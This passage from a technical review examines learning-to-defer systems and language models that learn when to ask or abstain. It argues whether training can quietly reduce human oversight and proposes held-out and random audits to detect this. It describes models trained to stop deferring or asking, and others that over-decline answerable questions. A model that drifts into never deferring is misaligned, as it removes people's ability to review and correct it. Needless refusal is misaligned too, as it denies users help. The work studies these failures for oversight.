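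| α below 1 (Mozannar and Sontag) | Training effort spent on the expert's cases | Full data and a validation set with expert answers | Accuracy up by 0.3 to 1.3 points in selected tests, and a more accurate expert on deferred images. Can cause over-deferral |
| Loss without smoothing (Liu and colleagues, 2024) | Underfitting caused by a price | Full data | Lower target loss in 47 of 48 comparisons. Deferral fell in 36 and rose in 12 |
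| PiCCE (Liu and colleagues, 2026) | Underfitting caused by several experts | Every expert's answer on every case | Lower error in 55 of 56 comparisons and less deferral in all 56, but most of the gain probably came from the classifier |
| Realizable surrogates (Mozannar and colleagues; Mao and colleagues) | Missing a perfect division of labour | Full data | Large gains on synthetic data and small ones on real data |
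| Threshold correction (Narasimhan and colleagues) | Underfitting caused by a price | Full data, and held-out labels to correct overconfidence | More accurate at most deferral rates. A better classifier may explain much of it |
| Rejector training (Narasimhan and colleagues) | Underfitting caused by a price | Full data, with held-out expert answers if the classifier memorises | More accurate at most deferral rates. Can collapse to never deferring on memorised data |
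| Rule trained on the difference in correctness (Jitkrittum and colleagues) | Confidence thresholds that ignore the expert's strengths | Held-out labels and expert answers | More accurate at equal deferral rates with a fixed classifier, for specialists, noisy labels and shifted data. Can overfit |
| Density-ratio losses (Soen and colleagues) | The same, and rates that change | Held-out labels and expert answers | First or second on altered data at equal deferral rates, and no clear gain on clean data |
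| Workload assignment (Alves and colleagues) | Experts with limited time | One expert's answer per case | Beat random assignment clearly in five of six scenarios, with the share deferred fixed in advance |
| Budgeted queries (DeSalvo and colleagues) | The cost of expert answers in training | Labels, and at most one expert's answer per case | The same accuracy with under 40% of the queries, but no evidence of better deferral |

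## Whether these failures show optimisation removing human oversight

A system that stops deferring also stops showing its cases to people. That suggests a wider argument about human oversight, meaning people's ability to see what an automated system decides and to correct it:

1. In some systems, a person sees a case only if the model defers it.
2. Training can push deferral below the level that the stated objective warrants.
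3. The figures developers usually report, such as classifier accuracy and training loss, do not reveal this.
4. So optimisation can reduce oversight without anyone choosing to reduce it.

Each of the first three premises holds for some systems and fails for others, which limits how far the conclusion reaches.

### Which cases a person still sees

The first premise is true of some real systems. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag gave the example of content moderation at Facebook and other platforms, where an algorithm filtered the posts that were easily recognised as inappropriate and a team of people screened the rest. If such an algorithm handles more posts, the moderators see fewer. But if a hospital has a radiologist sign every report, a person is involved in every case, regardless of the deferral rule.

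Designers also have to choose to use a deferral system. Mozannar and colleagues favour this arrangement partly because people who get a model's answer as a second opinion tend to rely on it too much when it is wrong. In a deferral system, a human judges the deferred cases independently, and the designers accept that nobody will check the cases the model keeps. But they may not have chosen how many cases it keeps.

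### Three causes of a low deferral rate

A low deferral rate supports the second premise only if the optimal rate under the objective is higher. A low rate can have three causes, and each needs a different remedy.

One cause is an objective that values people only for their accuracy. The target loss rewards consulting the expert only for the errors this avoids, so the best deferral rate tends to fall as the classifier improves. Suppose that in the invented example of 60 easy and 40 hard cases, a new classifier is right on 90% of the hard cases instead of 60%. It now beats the expert on both groups, so the best system never defers, even if asking is free. Training has optimised the objective correctly, and people no longer see the cases because whoever wrote the objective gave their review no value of its own.

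An objective can also contain a price that nobody set on purpose. *PACT* (2026), a study of robots that help people with tasks, rewards a robot with 1 for correctly acting without a question and 1 − c for asking a necessary one. An unnecessary question earns −c, and failing to ask when it should earns −1. If a question is necessary with probability p, staying silent earns 1 − 2p on average and asking earns p − c, so the best policy asks only when p exceeds (1 + c)/3. Even at c = 0, the robot should stay silent unless the chance that it needs help is above one third, because a needless question forfeits the reward for acting alone. (The threshold is a calculation from the reward formula, not a result from the study.)

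The second cause is a surrogate that does not match the intended objective. Mozannar and Sontag's loss has this problem when α is above 1, and the logarithmic realizable surrogate has it when the penalty for deferring is high. Minimising either loss leads to less deferral than the designers wanted, and more data would not fix this.

The third is a deferral rule misjudged on finite data, for example because the classifier has memorised its training examples. The objective and the surrogate may both be sound, and the remedy is to judge deferral on held-out cases.

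Only the second and third causes support the premise that optimisation removes human oversight. The collapse of the mixture-of-experts system in 2020 seems to have resulted from both an inconsistent loss and memorisation. But other faults increase deferral, and the underfitting caused by a penalty for deferring raised deferral more often than it lowered it. The published results therefore show that training can make models defer too rarely, but they give no reason to think that it usually does.

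### Language models that learn when to ask

Language models and the multi-step agents built on them often learn when to ask through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different responses and those that earn more reward become more likely. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how often models asked or declined to answer, either during this training or before and after it. The rate fell in some studies and rose or held steady in others.

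*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) reports the closest match to never-defer collapse. A seven-billion-parameter model had to work out which item a shopper meant by a phrase such as "that jacket". It could ask a scripted user up to three questions before answering. The reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, minus 0.1 for each question. The model was first trained to imitate an oracle that knew the right item. After this training, it asked the right number of questions in 98% of test dialogues and earned an average reward of 0.938.

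Khebour and Krishnaswamy then trained it further with GRPO, a common method that samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The model kept asking questions in all five runs, but in one it stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 of the 11,035 training dialogues. By the end of that run, it answered after one question in 84% of the test dialogues that needed two or more, and its average reward had dropped to 0.881.

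The penalty for asking a question can't explain this. With two candidates left, a guess has an expected reward of 0, while a question that identifies the right one leads to 0.9. The stated objective therefore favoured asking, but training moved the model away from asking. GRPO gives every question and answer in a dialogue the same credit, and only about 9% of the training dialogues needed a second question. Once the model rarely asks a second question, its attempts contain little evidence of what one is worth. This resembles training with realizable surrogates, where an option that falls behind early gets little further push. This explanation is an inference, because the experiment did not isolate the cause.

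Khebour and Krishnaswamy got better results with a second method, in which they froze the language model and trained only a small component to choose between a question and an answer that the model had drafted. All five runs ended with a reward of about 0.940. This method is similar to post-hoc deferral, although the component also received a running list of the remaining candidates.

In other cases, the reward itself is the cause. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on about 40,000 competition maths problems. A right answer earned 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earned 0. Every problem in standard training was answerable, so a guess could score higher than "I don't know" but never lower. One model declined 30% of a set of unanswerable maths problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three also declined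 less often.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned a reward. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable problems each model declined and the percentage of ordinary school maths problems it answered correctly.

| Model | Declined, standard training | Declined, with 10% unanswerable | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy, with 10% unanswerable |
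|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 81 | 90 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 | 85 | 90 | 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | 79 | 83 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 | 4 | 80 | 80 |

The repair worked in three of the four models, and the smallest one learned to decline only when 30% of its training problems were unanswerable. As with memorisation, the training data contain no examples in which holding back is rewarded. Here, however, the cause is the choice of problems and rewards, and it would apply even to a model that had memorised nothing. The experiment does not pass declined questions to a person, so it measures only half of what deferral involves. *AbstentionBench* (2025) also found that a model became worse at declining unanswerable questions after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

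### A collapse in the other direction

Penalising wrong answers to encourage deferral can make a model decline almost everything. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule that gives 1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining. A model that is right with probability q should answer when q exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.82 for λ = 4.5.

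Let v be the score that controls whether the model answers, and p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)) the resulting probability of answering. Training moves v on a given question in proportion to

$$p(1-p)\,\big[(1+\lambda)q-\lambda-\beta(v-v_0)\big].$$

The first part of the bracket is the average gain from answering. The last part, with strength β, is a standard penalty for drifting from the original model, whose score was $v_0$. Both are multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.001. As the model stops answering, this factor shrinks the effect of both the reward that could make it answer again and the penalty that should have kept it answering.

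If every question had its own score, the model would still learn something close to the right rule. But questions share parameters, so when answering loses reward on average, training on the questions the model gets wrong also makes it less likely to answer the ones it gets right.

Che and colleagues tested this on factual questions with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. On 500 held-out questions from a group on which the model was highly accurate, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, though it was still right 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer. In a control that removed the reward signal from the questions the model did badly on, the median stayed at 1.000. With a larger model, the probability fell just as quickly and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

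If each declined question went to a person, this would be extreme over-deferral. But p(1 − p) also approaches zero as p approaches 1, so the same mechanism could plausibly lock a model into never declining where answering is rewarded on average. Che and colleagues did not test that case.

GRPO training can make a model decline too rarely because it divides each attempt's reward by the spread of rewards in its group. When only one attempt in a group is an answer and the rest decline, a wrong answer at −4.5 gets the same weight as a right answer at 1. The effective λ becomes 1, the threshold for answering falls from 0.82 to 0.5, and training encourages answers that the stated rule penalises. The training signal therefore does not match the objective, though only while the model answers rarely.

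Their repair makes the model answer every question and report its confidence, then sets the threshold for declining after training. With this change, the smaller model went from answering 47% of questions to about 80%, and its accuracy rose too. Threshold correction also applies the penalty for deferring only after training.

Reinforcement learning can also preserve or increase a model's tendency to ask questions. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), models whose earlier training data included questions kept asking them throughout reinforcement learning, while models without such data slowly learned to ask. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) found that agents trained with reinforcement learning asked more questions than agents trained to imitate examples.

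A fall in the number of questions may be an improvement. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) rewarded questions for how much they revealed about the user's goal, and requests for clarification dropped from 4.2 to 1.3 per task. The paper attributes the drop to better-aimed questions.

### Which reports hide the loss

The third premise is right about training curves. In the collapse that Che and colleagues describe, the average reward starts below zero and rises towards it as the model stops answering, so the model appears to be improving. Classifier accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either, since in the mixture-of-experts system it kept improving as deferral disappeared.

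Ordinary benchmarks can also miss the problem because they supply all the information a task needs. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or made unclear three to five necessary details in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and gave agents a tool for asking about them. On the database tasks, four leading models of early 2026 succeeded 86% to 91% of the time with full information, but 5% to 39% when they had to ask for what was missing. The weakest model asked about 14% of the missing details and the strongest asked about 61%. On the programming tasks, no model asked about more than 37%.

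These results show that a high score on tasks with no missing details is a poor predictor of whether a model will consult anyone. They don't show that training made models ask less, because they concern finished models. When Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model with rewards for relevant questions and a deduction for irrelevant ones, it found more of the missing details, asked more precisely and completed more tasks.

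A sceptic would be largely right to answer that the system's error on held-out data exposes the fault, and that any competent team would measure it. The test reward of the GRPO run that stopped asking second questions fell visibly, but by only 0.057, because over 90% of the test dialogues needed at most one question. Only a breakdown by the number of questions needed showed how completely the behaviour had changed.

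The test also needs the expert's answers on the cases the system keeps, which a working system usually lacks. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a deferral policy that must learn from human feedback on only the cases it chose to defer. If such a system stops deferring, it no longer collects the evidence that it should defer.

The conclusion therefore holds only in a narrower form. If nobody measures the whole system on cases that people have also judged, training can reduce human review without anyone choosing that. A team that does measure it and still deploys the system has chosen to accept less human review.

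### What the target loss leaves out

Even if never deferring is optimal under the stated objective, it may still be a problem, because people may value human review for reasons other than accuracy. A patient or a regulator may want a named person to answer for a decision, and people who see cases regularly may notice that a model has started to fail.

If that value is the same for every reviewed case, it works like a discount on the price of asking. With a value of v errors per review, the system should defer when

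$$a(x)\;\ge\;\max_y\eta_y(x)+c-v .$$

In the invented example, never deferring is best at c = 0.3. But if each review is worth just over 0.05 of an error, deferring the 40 hard cases is better. Whether never deferring is optimal can therefore depend on the value given to a review, which most of the losses discussed so far implicitly set to zero.

It is harder to design a deferral rule that helps people notice failures, because deferral sends them the cases where the model's estimated accuracy is low. Suppose a new X-ray machine reduced the classifier's accuracy on the easy cases from 95% to 70%, while its confidence stayed high. The system would keep those cases, and the radiologists would go on seeing only hard ones. A deferral rule that is optimal under the target loss can therefore still be poor at alerting people to failures, and a higher deferral rate would not necessarily fix this.

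More deferral also takes up more human attention, which matters because many of the known faults cause over-deferral. A team that receives thousands of needless cases has less time for the cases that need review. Training a model to hold back more often can lead to needless deferrals. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested a model fine-tuned to decline questions that its sources couldn't answer. The model also declined 395 answerable questions, on which other systems were right 66% of the time on average.

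Another objection is that most of the evidence comes from simulated experts. The language-model studies also simulated the human, with a scripted user in Khebour and Krishnaswamy's study and another language model in that of Trinh and colleagues. Simulated experts probably exaggerate the accuracy lost when a system never defers, because their strengths follow simple patterns that a deferral rule can learn. Using simulated experts matters less to the argument about memorisation, which depends mainly on the classifier. But none of these experiments showed a working organisation losing human review because of how it trained a model.

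### Checks that would detect lost review

At every training checkpoint, developers can record coverage and the target loss on held-out cases that an expert has also answered. When coverage rises, a falling loss suggests a better classifier, while a rising loss fits the pattern of a never-defer collapse. Developers should also break both figures down by type of case, since the cases that need a person may be too few to change the average much.

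Before deployment, testers can plant cases known to need a person, as Trinh and colleagues did, and measure how many the system hands over and how many of its requests were necessary. Counting questions is not enough, because GRPO can produce a model that asks a fixed series of questions whatever the user replies, as *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) found. Testers would catch this by changing the replies and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

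The test needs repeating whenever the underlying model changes. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) estimated the confidence level above which different language models acted without a person. This threshold differed by 38 percentage points between two sizes of GPT-5 and by 25 between two sizes of Qwen3.5. An update meant to save money could therefore change the amount of human review even if the instructions stayed the same.

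After deployment, the most direct check is to send people a random sample of the cases the system *kept*, without showing them its answers. Suppose the system in the invented example never defers, asking a person is free, and the organisation audits 200 cases, of which about 80 are hard. If errors are independent, the person would be right and the classifier wrong on about 27 of the hard cases, and the reverse would be true on about 7. That gap is too large to put down to chance. On the easy cases, the figures would be about 5 and 11. The audit would show that the system defers too rarely and which cases it should hand over. The audit needs a reliable source for the true labels, such as a panel or the patient's later diagnosis.

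A random audit also catches failures that no deferral rule accounts for, though rare ones require a larger sample. Reviewers need to check about 300 kept cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of an error that affects 1% of them. The organisation should set the audit's sample size separately from the deferral rule and leave it out of the training objective, so that a penalty for deferring cannot reduce it.
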